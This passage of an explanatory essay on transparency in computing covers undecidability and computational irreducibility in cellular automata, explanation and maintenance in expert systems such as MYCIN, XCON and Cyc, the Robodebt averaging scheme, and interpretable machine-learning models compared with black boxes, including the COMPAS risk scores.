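2. A programmer could then use H to write a program D. Given the text of any program, D uses H to find out whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. If H predicts that it stops, D runs for ever. If H predicts that it runs for ever, D stops.
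3. Now run D on its own text. If H predicts that D stops, D runs for ever, and if H predicts that D runs for ever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. Alan Turing proved essentially this in 1936.
4. A programmer can translate any program and its input into a starting pattern for the Game of Life, following a fixed recipe, so that a chosen cell comes alive only if the program stops.
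5. A general method for telling whether a chosen cell will ever come alive would therefore also tell us which programs stop. Step 3 rules that out, so there is no such method.

Mathematicians call such a question undecidable, meaning that no single method can answer it for every pattern. It is still easy to answer for many particular patterns, like the row of three.

It also requires an infinite grid. An automaton with fixed rules on a finite grid has a finite number of arrangements, so it must eventually repeat one and then cycle. In principle, one can answer any question about it by running it for long enough. In practice this may not help much, since a 25 × 25 grid whose sites can each be free, occupied or regenerating has about 10²⁹⁸ possible arrangements.

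The Kalmykovs' grass, spreading from one plant, is among the easier cases to predict. On an unlimited grid, exactly 1,503,001 plants are alive at step 1,000, and we can calculate that number without running the model.

### Is there a shortcut?

Wolfram argued in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that many systems have no formula like the one for the grass. He called this computational irreducibility. It concerns questions that have an answer, such as whether a certain cell in Rule 110 will be 1 after a million steps. You can always find out by running the rule for a million steps, but Wolfram claimed that often no other method takes substantially less work.

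If he is right, a person could check every event in such a system against the rule and still have no explanation of the outcome much shorter than the full record. The model would be a white box by the Kalmykovs' standard of operational transparency, but it would fail Lipton's test of simulatability, because nobody could work through a million steps in a reasonable time.

Nobody has proved that Rule 110 is irreducible in this sense. *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) provides the strongest support, showing that predicting Rule 110 is as hard as any problem an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps. If many processors working in parallel could predict it dramatically faster, they could solve all those other problems dramatically faster too. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved that it isn't.

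There is also evidence that irreducibility matters less than it seems to. In 1984 the programmer Bill Gosper published a method for the Game of Life, now known as Hashlife, that stores the results for blocks of cells it has already computed and reuses them when the same blocks recur. For highly repetitive patterns it can jump ahead by billions of steps, so a system that can perform any computation may still have shortcuts for many of the starting patterns people care about.

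Israeli and Goldenfeld made a more general objection in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004). They grouped the cells of simple automata into blocks, discarded some of the detail in each block, and looked for a new rule that correctly predicted how the blocks would change. They often found one, even for Rule 110, and sometimes the new rule was so simple that its results could be predicted without running it. The logistic equation does something similar for plants, though less exactly. It doesn't predict which sites are occupied, but a farmer who only wants to know when the field will be half full doesn't need to follow every plant.

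## Rule-based AI, whose conclusions can be traced

An automaton applies one small set of rules to every cell of a grid, whereas an expert system applies a larger set of written rules to a single case, such as a sick patient or a customer's order. Its developers collect the rules from experts in the subject. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 book about a medical expert system, divides such a program into two main parts, a knowledge base that holds the facts and rules and an inference engine that applies them.

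### Following five rules

Suppose a farmer's crop is doing badly and he consults a program with these rules:

1. If water stands on the soil after rain, the drainage is poor.
2. If the drainage is poor and the lower leaves are yellow, the roots are short of air.
3. If the roots are short of air, dig a drain.
4. If the drainage is not poor and the lower leaves are yellow, the plants are short of nitrogen.
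5. If the plants are short of nitrogen, add fertiliser.

In forward chaining, the engine starts from the facts. If the farmer enters that water stands on the soil and the lower leaves are yellow, rule 1 adds the fact that the drainage is poor. Rule 2 then applies and adds another fact, and rule 3 recommends a drain.

In backward chaining, the engine starts from the question and looks for facts only when a rule needs them.

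| Step | What the program tries to find out | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | what the farmer should do | he has asked | tries rule 3 |
| 2 | whether the roots are short of air | rule 3 | tries rule 2 |
| 3 | whether the drainage is poor | rule 2 | tries rule 1 |
| 4 | whether water stands on the soil | rule 1 | asks the farmer: yes |
| 5 | whether the lower leaves are yellow | rule 2 | asks the farmer: yes |
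| 6 | whether the plants are short of nitrogen | rule 5 | rule 4 fails, because the drainage is poor |

After step 5 the program can recommend a drain, and step 6 rules out fertiliser.

At step 4 the farmer might want to know why the program is asking about standing water. According to the rows above, standing water would show that the drainage is poor, which would help to show that the roots are short of air, which would be a reason to dig a drain. If he later asks how the program reached its advice, it can trace the same record back from the drain to the two facts he supplied. The record also shows why the program didn't recommend fertiliser.

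This explanation has complete faithfulness, meaning that it matches what the program actually computed, because the program wrote the record as it went along.

### MYCIN

Doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s. It advised on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis, often before a laboratory had identified the organism. It had about 450 rules and relied mainly on backward chaining.

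Few medical rules are certain, so MYCIN's rules had certainty factors. One rule gave E. coli a factor of 0.4 if a patient with bacterial meningitis was taking corticosteroids. Another gave it 0.2 if the patient was an adult alcoholic. For a patient who met the conditions of both, MYCIN added the second factor to the first after scaling it by the remaining doubt:

0.4 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.52

A doctor could check this sum but would have struggled to say what 0.52 meant. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the same book, explains that a certainty factor combined the strength of the evidence with the importance of acting on it. A high number could therefore mean that E. coli was likely, or that it would be dangerous to leave untreated.

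*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN explained its reasoning. The program kept a tree of its goals, the rules it had tried for each goal, and why any rule had failed. In one consultation, it asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY, and MYCIN printed the rule it was working on, separating the conditions it had already established from the one it still needed. A second WHY brought up the next rule in the chain. The doctor then typed HOW and the number of a condition, and MYCIN named the rule it had used to establish that condition. For another condition, it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the doctor had answered.

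Yu, Fagan and others on the team also tested the program's advice, in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. They collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases. One came from MYCIN, five from Stanford specialists, and one each from a research fellow, a junior doctor, a medical student and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight outside specialists rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written any of them.

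| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" or better | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 of 10 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 1 of 10 |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5% | 0.4 of 10 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 of 10 |

MYCIN beat the highest-rated specialist by two ratings out of 80, so the study shows that it was about as good as the specialists but is weak evidence that it was better. Scores were low for everyone partly because the raters disagreed with each other. In one case, four raters prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted to add a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. The study didn't test MYCIN's explanations, because the raters saw only the prescriptions.

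Doctors never used MYCIN routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, from the same book, attributes this to practical problems. A consultation could take half an hour or more, and doctors would have had to find a terminal and type in laboratory results that were already on other hospital computers. Most were also satisfied with their own way of choosing antibiotics. In the team's survey, doctors ranked the ability to explain advice as the most important requirement for such a program, and MYCIN had that ability. Active work on MYCIN stopped in 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its knowledge out of date.

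### What the trace leaves out

William Clancey joined the project in 1975 and was soon puzzled by one of its simplest rules, a rule against giving tetracycline to young children. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't understand why the rule was correct.

Clancey later tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, and found that its explanations were little help to them. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, he explains that the reason for the tetracycline rule is that the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could show that it had applied the rule, but it had no information about this reason. A doctor who knows the reason also knows to break the rule when the patient would otherwise die of an infection.

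Wallis and Shortliffe give a similar example. MYCIN had a rule for prescribing the antibiotic carbenicillin with a drug of another type, but the rule didn't include the fact that the two work better together.

The farmer's program has the same gap. Rule 2 is sound for wheat, whose roots suffocate in waterlogged soil, but wrong for rice, which carries air down to its roots through its stems. A farmer whose rice has yellow leaves would get bad advice, and the trace would show no error. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) make a related criticism of programs like MYCIN, that their rules often don't specify the limits of the knowledge they contain.

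MYCIN also couldn't explain why it did things in a particular order. Its rule about alcoholics and meningitis checked first that the patient was over 17 and then that the patient was an alcoholic. The age condition was there only to stop the program from asking whether a small child drank, but it looked exactly like the medical conditions around it. Swapping the two conditions would have left the rule logically the same, but the program would have started asking whether small children were alcoholics.

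The order of the rules was even less meaningful, because MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, which was the order people had entered them. If a student asked why MYCIN had considered one possibility before another, the reason was often just the order of entry.

Clancey thought that an explanation only has to connect a rule to something the reader already understands, such as the idea that a drug can have unwanted effects on the body. He accepted that every explanation leaves something unexplained. The reason for the tetracycline rule, for example, depends on the chemistry of bone, which in turn depends on the theory of chemical bonds. He also accepted that many doctors who followed such rules couldn't readily justify them.

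To show that this was possible, he wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. Its explanation of the alcoholism rule was that alcoholics may inhale fluid from the mouth and throat, which carries organisms into the lungs. He also helped rebuild MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which stored its diagnostic strategy separately from its medical facts. That took many hours of consulting the people who had written the rules, because nobody had recorded what each condition was for.

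So people can write down the reasons that if-then rules leave out, if they are willing to do the work. But by 1993 Clancey no longer thought of a justification as an objective record of why a rule is true. He had come to see a "glass box" as a relation between a design and the practices of the people who use it. He wrote that if he could start again, he would give MYCIN to medical students and challenge them to find real cases that defeated it.

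### What happens as the rules multiply

Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, had more success than the MYCIN team in getting an expert system into daily use. Its customers ordered computers as long lists of parts, and the lists were often incomplete or inconsistent. *R1* (McDermott, 1981) describes a program that corrected each order and drew diagrams of how the order's 90 or so components fitted together. R1, which Digital later called XCON, had been in regular use since January 1980. It worked mostly by forward chaining, and it usually had enough knowledge to choose each action without trying alternatives.

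R1 began with fewer than 800 rules. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987), Soloway and colleagues reported that it had grown to 6,200, and that about half of them changed every year, or around twelve every working day. They called its performance satisfactory but said the program was becoming harder to change.

Suppose someone adds a sixth rule to the farmer's program, that clay soil has poor drainage. This is true of most clay. But on a clay field that already has good drains, the program will conclude that the drainage is poor, so rule 4 will fail and the program won't advise the farmer to add fertiliser. If the leaves are yellow, it will tell him to dig a drain, even though the field already has good ones. The person who wrote rule 6 may never have looked at the rules about nitrogen.

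Five rules make 10 pairs, 450 make about 101,000 and 6,200 make over 19 million. The rules in most pairs don't interact, but a maintainer has to know which ones do. The engine can also create connections that nobody intended. McDermott wrote R1 in a language whose engine tended to favour the rule with the most detailed conditions when several applied at once. An extra condition meant to make a rule safer could therefore make it run sooner. Digital responded with a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it.

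To avoid pointless questions, MYCIN ignored evidence with a combined certainty of 0.2 or less. Two rules that each gave an organism a certainty of 0.1 produced only 0.19, too little to put it on the list of possible causes. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the team sometimes chose certainty factors with this cut-off in mind. A factor that looked like a medical judgment about one rule could therefore depend on the cut-off and on the other rules.

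A technician could still trace any single XCON order, but it had become hard to predict how changing a rule would affect future orders. This resembles the problem with cellular automata, where knowing all the rules doesn't always provide a quick way to predict the outcome.

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought expert systems needed far more rules. He argued that they failed outside their specialities because they lacked common sense, such as the knowledge that people stop buying things after they die. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. He expected Cyc would contain enough knowledge by the mid-1990s to learn mainly by reading. Instead, people went on writing and checking its knowledge for decades, and in a 2022 history of the project Lenat called it a thirty-million-rule system.

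In a well-known story about Cyc, a man called Fred was shaving with an electric razor. Cyc contained the rule that people have no electrical parts. It treated Fred and his razor as one object, which did have electrical parts, and asked whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving. No single rule in the story looks foolish by itself, but the developers could find the mistake by following the reasoning, which is the great advantage of such a system. However, they had to find such mistakes one at a time.

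Lenat's team also found that they couldn't keep so much knowledge consistent, so they divided it into contexts. Vampires could then exist in a novel but not in a hospital. Cyc found some commercial customers, but it never learned by reading as Lenat had hoped. Lenat, who died in 2023, remained critical of neural networks. Kalmykov and Kalmykov report that he compared modern AI to a patient who has lost the side of the brain responsible for logic. They also list the vagueness of ordinary words, of which Fred's razor is a good example, among the barriers that have held symbolic AI back since the 1970s.

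### Where people still write rules by hand

Enthusiasm for expert systems faded in the late 1980s, partly because they cost so much to maintain, but the method stayed in use under plainer names. In 2026 governments still calculate taxes and benefits with written rules, banks use them to flag suspicious payments, and programmers use them to list the commands that an AI agent may run without asking. Proof checkers, which verify each step of a mathematical proof, also apply fixed rules. Other programs learn short lists of rules from data, so nobody has to write them.

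Hospital software still uses rules much like MYCIN's to warn doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. Doctors can read these warnings easily but often ignore them. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many alerts are correct in general but irrelevant to the patient, such as a warning about a combination the patient has taken safely for years.

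### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a much simpler calculation than any of these systems. From 2015 the government compared the earnings that welfare recipients had reported with tax office records. Welfare payments depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records usually gave a total for a longer period, often a year. If people didn't supply more detailed records, the scheme divided the total evenly between the fortnights.

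Suppose a benefit pays $530 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar the person earns above $100. These rates are simpler than the real ones. A shop worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, when she earns nothing. The tax office records her income for the year as $26,000, and dividing by 26 gives $1,000 a fortnight.

| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
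|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on the benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in each payment | $0 | $450 |
| Correct payment each fortnight | $530 | $80 |
| Correct total for 13 fortnights | $6,890 | $1,040 |
| Amount she received | $6,890 | $6,890 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

She reported everything correctly, and the tax record is also correct. The debt comes entirely from the assumption that she earned the same amount every fortnight. Averaging would give the right answer for someone with a steady job all year, but many people on welfare have irregular work.

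Before Robodebt, staff sometimes averaged incomes, but they usually looked for better evidence, for instance by asking the employer for pay records. Under the new scheme, the people accused of owing money had to find this evidence themselves, which might mean finding payslips from several years earlier. Some logged in and confirmed the annual total, which was accurate, without realising that this could produce a debt.

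The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it from about 381,000 of them. The government had already agreed to repay the money and pay another A$112 million in a class-action settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with social security law. Ministers and officials went ahead without changing the law, and the Commission found that officials later misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments. The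 Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

Robodebt lacked transparency even though anyone who can divide by 26 can follow its arithmetic. It was clearly a white box by the usual standard in machine learning, which is that a person can work through the whole calculation. A MYCIN-style trace of the shop worker's debt would also have been completely faithful. It would have derived the $5,850 debt from an income of $1,000 a fortnight, and that income from $26,000 divided by 26.

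The model left out essential information about when she earned the money. Like the logistic equation, it worked with a total and couldn't distinguish between two very different situations that produced the same total. A person could read every line of the calculation and miss this unless they knew how casual workers earn their living.

The trace would also have given no reason to believe that the rule was right, the same gap Clancey found in MYCIN. MYCIN's tetracycline rule had a good reason behind it that nobody had put in the program, but Robodebt's averaging rule had none. A request for the rule's legal authority should have stopped the scheme.

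Many people who received debt notices also didn't know how the government had calculated the amount. Printing the formula in every letter would have helped them challenge their debts, but it probably wouldn't have been enough to end the scheme. Journalists and academics were already explaining the averaging error in public by January 2017, and the government kept relying on averaging alone until November 2019.

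During those years a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging couldn't establish a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't read them. Most Australians first heard about the 2014 legal advice from the Royal Commission's hearings, eight years after the lawyers wrote it.

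## Learned models that people can read, and what they cost in accuracy

People wrote MYCIN's rules and Robodebt's formula, but a program can also learn rules, weights or curves from past records. A learned model is interpretable if a person can read it without needing a second model to explain it. Many people assume that interpretable models predict less accurately than opaque ones, but researchers disagree about how often that is true.

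### Adding up points

A scoring system adds or subtracts a few points for each fact about a case. Doctors have designed hundreds of them by hand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that a program called RiskSLIM learned from criminal records. It estimates the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison:

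- two or more earlier arrests: 1 point
- a longer record of arrests: 1 more point
- an earlier arrest under a local ordinance: 1 point
- aged 18 to 24 at release: 1 point
- aged 40 or over at release: minus 1 point

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A man released at 22 with two earlier arrests, neither under a local ordinance, gets one point for the arrests and one for his age, so his risk is 73.1%. With the same record at 45, he would score 0, and his risk would be 26.9%.

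RiskSLIM searches for whole-number points between −10 and 10 that fit the records well, with a penalty for each item used. With 20 candidate items, the points can be assigned in about 10²⁶ ways, so the program has to rule out most of them without trying them. Before using RiskSLIM, one of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand.

### Adding up curves

This scoring system treats everyone between 25 and 39 alike. A generalised additive model replaces the points with a curve for each feature, so that risk can rise slowly at some ages and quickly at others:

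log odds = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here x₁ might be a patient's age and f₁ the curve for age. The log odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained such a model to predict death from pneumonia. The table shows how the model reaches its prediction for two patients with a temperature above 41.5°C, which adds about a full point. The calculation assumes that all their other features are average and add nothing.

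| | Patient aged 86 | Patient aged 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age | +0.35 | −0.27 |
| Temperature | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Total | −0.85 | −1.47 |
| Probability of death | 30% | 19% |

Training starts with a flat curve for each feature. The program uses one feature to fit a very small tree to the remaining errors, then adds the result to that feature's curve. It repeats this for each feature in turn, cycling through them all many times. Caruana and colleagues ran this procedure on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results.

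A sum of separate curves can't represent an interaction, such as cancer being most dangerous in the youngest adults. The researchers therefore let the program add a few terms that each depend on two features, and a person can read each term as a coloured map. The program chose 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

### Splitting records and listing rules

Suppose the ecologist has records of 100 fields, and her plant spread in half of them.

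| Kind of field | Number of fields | Plant spread in |
|---|---|---|
| Wet, not grazed | 35 | 31 |
| Wet, grazed | 25 | 11 |
| Dry, not grazed | 15 | 5 |
| Dry, grazed | 25 | 3 |

A program that builds a decision tree usually starts with the single test that helps most. If it tests only whether the soil is wet, and predicts that the plant spreads in wet fields, it makes 26 mistakes. If it tests only for grazing, it makes 28, so it tests the soil first. Adding a test for grazing in the wet fields reduces the mistakes from 26 to 23, while adding one in the dry fields changes nothing. The finished tree predicts that the plant will spread in a wet, ungrazed field, with a probability of 31/35, or 89%.

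Rudin defines the goal as minimising the share of mistakes plus λ times the size of the model. If λ is 0.01, each extra ending has to remove at least one mistake per hundred cases, and the grazing question does enough to stay. If λ is 0.05, each extra ending has to remove at least five, so the question is dropped.

Choosing one question at a time can miss good decision trees. If a plant spreads only on wet sand and dry clay, asking just "Is it wet?" or just "Is it clay?" may not help predict whether it will spread, but the two answers together determine it.

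Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, avoid this problem with a program called CORELS. It produces rule lists, in which the first rule that fits decides the prediction. One list predicts whether someone will be charged with a new crime within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
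3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

If the 22-year-old's two arrests count as prior offences, he fits rule 2 but not rule 1, so the prediction is yes. At 45 he would get a no. A reader can also see odd consequences, such as a man with no record getting a yes at 20 and a no on his 21st birthday.

CORELS builds lists one rule at a time. For each unfinished list, it calculates the lowest penalised error that any finished version of it could have. If that is higher than the penalised error of the best complete list so far, it discards the unfinished list and every list that extends it. When no unfinished lists remain, it has proved that no other list made from the same conditions has a lower penalised error on the training data.

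### When the readable forms stop being readable

All four forms get harder to read as they grow. A scoring system with 200 items still only requires addition, but nobody can keep all the items in mind. Each extra level in a tree can double the number of endings. In a rule list, the twentieth rule applies only to people who didn't match the first nineteen, so a reader has to remember all of those rules to know whom it covers. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, found that researchers often measure a model's complexity by its size, and that none of the work they surveyed measured how long people take to understand an explanation.

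Caruana and colleagues trained a second additive model to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. They used data on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each, and the resulting model had 4,456 terms, which is more graphs than anyone would study. They therefore sorted the terms by how much each one added to a particular patient's risk, and found that usually fewer than 100 mattered.

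For one high-risk patient, the four largest terms were the number of hospital stays ever and in the last 12, 6 and 3 months. Together they multiplied the odds of readmission by about three. But a stay last month counts in all four, so no single graph shows the effect of one more stay. Caruana and colleagues call the model surprisingly intelligible, which seems fair for the main reasons behind one prediction but overstated for the model as a whole.

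Rudin points out that a large model's decisions can sometimes be explained briefly. A bank might use a model with several hundred conditions, such as "at least four bad past trades", and refuse a loan if any one of them holds. To explain a refusal, the bank needs to show the customer only one condition that applies to her.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

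One of the less accurate methods learned readable rules, including one that said asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had relied on the rule to send asthmatics home, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

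The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without that feature, but they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually good care and so looked safe to send home. They chose logistic regression, in which anyone could find the weight on asthma and change it.

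Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on one of the project's datasets. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They kept 4,352 of the patients aside for testing. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project hadn't noticed. The curve for heart rate had a strange shape because the records contained no rates between 40 and 120. Apparently someone had entered every normal rate as zero.

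Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the asthma problem. The test patients came from the same records and had received the same care, so a model that treats asthma as protective predicts their deaths slightly better than one that doesn't. This is a strong argument for readable models, even if they are no more accurate than opaque ones.

The repair still depends on medical knowledge. An expert can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, but the records don't show by how much. At zero, the model treats an asthmatic like any other patient with the same symptoms, which is probably still too optimistic. Another option, described in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), is to add a feature closely correlated with asthma and retrain. For example, if the records showed whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient, retraining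 could shift the lower risk from the asthma term to the specialist's care.

The jumps in the age curve at 67 and 86 are harder to judge. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the second might reflect how doctors treat the very old, or might not be real. They warn that the model isn't causal, although it is tempting to read its graphs that way.

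### Three rules against COMPAS

American courts use COMPAS in decisions about bail and parole, but its secrecy made it hard to say whether it was worth using. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published records from Broward County, Florida, and argued that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Angelino and colleagues used the records of 6,907 people to test whether a short rule list could match it.

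They divided the people into ten groups, learned a rule list from nine groups and tested it on the tenth, and did this ten times. They counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of a new charge.

| Method | Average accuracy | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| CORELS rule lists | 66.5% | age, sex and prior offences |
| COMPAS | 66.0% | answers to more than 130 questions |
| Predicting "no" for everyone | 54% | nothing |

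The difference in accuracy between the first two methods is far too small to matter, since each method's accuracy varied by almost two percentage points from group to group. Both were wrong about a third of the people.

The comparison wasn't quite even, because CORELS learned from people in the same county, while COMPAS had to score everyone before the outcomes were known. Turning COMPAS's ten scores into a yes or no also discards information. A more serious problem, which Matias Barenstein described in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), is that ProPublica kept too many people who reoffended, which raised the apparent rate of reoffending from about 36% to 45%. At 36%, predicting "no" for everyone would be right 64% of the time. The accuracies of CORELS and COMPAS would change as well, so this doesn't show that either method is useless, but 66% isn't a reliable estimate of the accuracy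 a court would see.

COMPAS and the rule lists both wrongly predicted new charges for black defendants more often than for white ones. None of the lists used race, even when the researchers made it available. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had more crimes on record, 4.4 on average compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Rudin thinks ProPublica was wrong to conclude that COMPAS depended on race just because race mattered in ProPublica's own simple model of the COMPAS scores. With a rule list, people can argue directly about whether it is fair to count prior offences when police may watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, without first having to guess what the model does.

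A short list is also easier to fill in correctly. If clerks get 1% of answers wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin adds that, according to its documentation, COMPAS would itself be an interpretable model if its owner published it. On her reading, the comparison in this case is between a readable model and a secret one, so it provides little evidence about models that are too complex to read.

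### The case for using only readable models

Rudin argues that people should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions unless they have seriously tried to replace them. For some of these decisions, she proposes banning black boxes when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would only require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem.

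One of her reasons is that separate explanations of a black box can't be completely faithful to it, a problem that matters most for neural networks. Another is that people need to combine a prediction with facts the model doesn't use. For example, the COMPAS score doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this may assume it does.

But Rudin's proposal would have a serious drawback if readable models were usually less accurate. She calls it a myth that they have to be, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on any fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a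 black box and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead, found no difference in performance from black boxes, and won a prize.

She supports this with an argument about the Rashomon set, which takes its name from Akira Kurosawa's film about witnesses who give conflicting accounts of one crime. Choose a family of models and find the smallest error that any of them makes. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within some small margin of that. The argument runs like this:

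1. A limited amount of data can't separate models that perform almost equally well.
2. So there are often many good models, and they differ in form.
3. If there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple enough to read.

In the COMPAS study, with 692 people in a test group, chance alone would typically move an accuracy of 66% by about 1.8 percentage points in either direction, so many models would be hard to tell apart by accuracy.

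The third step is a guess, as Rudin more or less admits. An enormous set could contain only slight variations on one complicated model. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest trying several very different algorithms as a practical check. If they all do about equally well, a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

The Rashomon set also means that a clear rule in a readable model may be only one of several that fit the data. Seven of the ten CORELS runs produced lists that predict "no" for a 24-year-old with two prior offences, and the other three produced lists that predict "yes". The lists performed about equally well, so the data can't justify choosing one over another, though the choice matters a great deal to the 24-year-old. Rudin still regards this variety as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that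 makes most sense to them.

### How large the gaps are

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) do not accept that the trade-off is a myth. In *Transparent Classification with Multilayer Logical Perceptrons and Random Binarization*, they say that interpretable rule-based models struggle to match complex models such as random forests, and they blame the way programs search for rules. They instead train a neural network whose units act like "and" and "or", forcing random batches of its weights to 0 or 1 during training so that it ends up as a set of rules. They share Rudin's aim but disagree with her about how good existing models are.

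The two hospital studies by Caruana and colleagues give a sense of the sizes involved.

| Model | AUC for pneumonia deaths | AUC for readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

An AUC gap of 0.01 means that the better model ranks one more pair of patients in a hundred correctly. Logistic regression's AUC is 0.014 below the best model's on pneumonia and 0.031 below it on readmission, and it was 0.09 below the neural network's on the other pneumonia dataset. The additive models close almost all of the gap wherever the table has a figure for them, but on readmission they need thousands of terms to do it, which makes them harder to read.

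A larger comparison by Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, supports this. They tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data.

The accuracy that readable models have to match keeps rising, though. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) introduced a version of TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table of up to 10,000 rows, it predicts the missing answers in seconds. With default settings, it scored 0.939, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, a leading program for boosted trees.

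These scores are normalised, so a large gap between them can reflect a small difference in accuracy. On each dataset the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0, however close together they are. If you rescale the pneumonia column above this way, the additive model with pairs gets 1 and random forests get 0.19, although their AUCs differ by only 0.012. A hospital deciding whether an opaque model is worth using needs the difference in AUC or, better still, the number of patients whose treatment would change.

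So for tables with meaningful columns, Rudin seems to be right that there is no necessary trade-off. But a list of three rules may still be less accurate than other models, and simple linear models clearly lose accuracy in some of these cases. The only way to find out how much accuracy a simple model loses is to train both it and a more complex model on the problem at hand, which Rudin's weaker proposal would require.

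### Why images and language are harder

Unlike a patient's age, a single pixel in a photograph of a bird means nothing by itself. If you move the camera slightly, almost every pixel changes, but the picture still shows the same bird. An additive model with one curve per pixel could not represent a beak. Rudin accepts that sparsity, her usual measure of readability, makes no sense for pixels.

Readability would also be valuable in models that analyze chest X-rays. One neural network had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which showed what equipment the hospital had used and nothing about the lungs.

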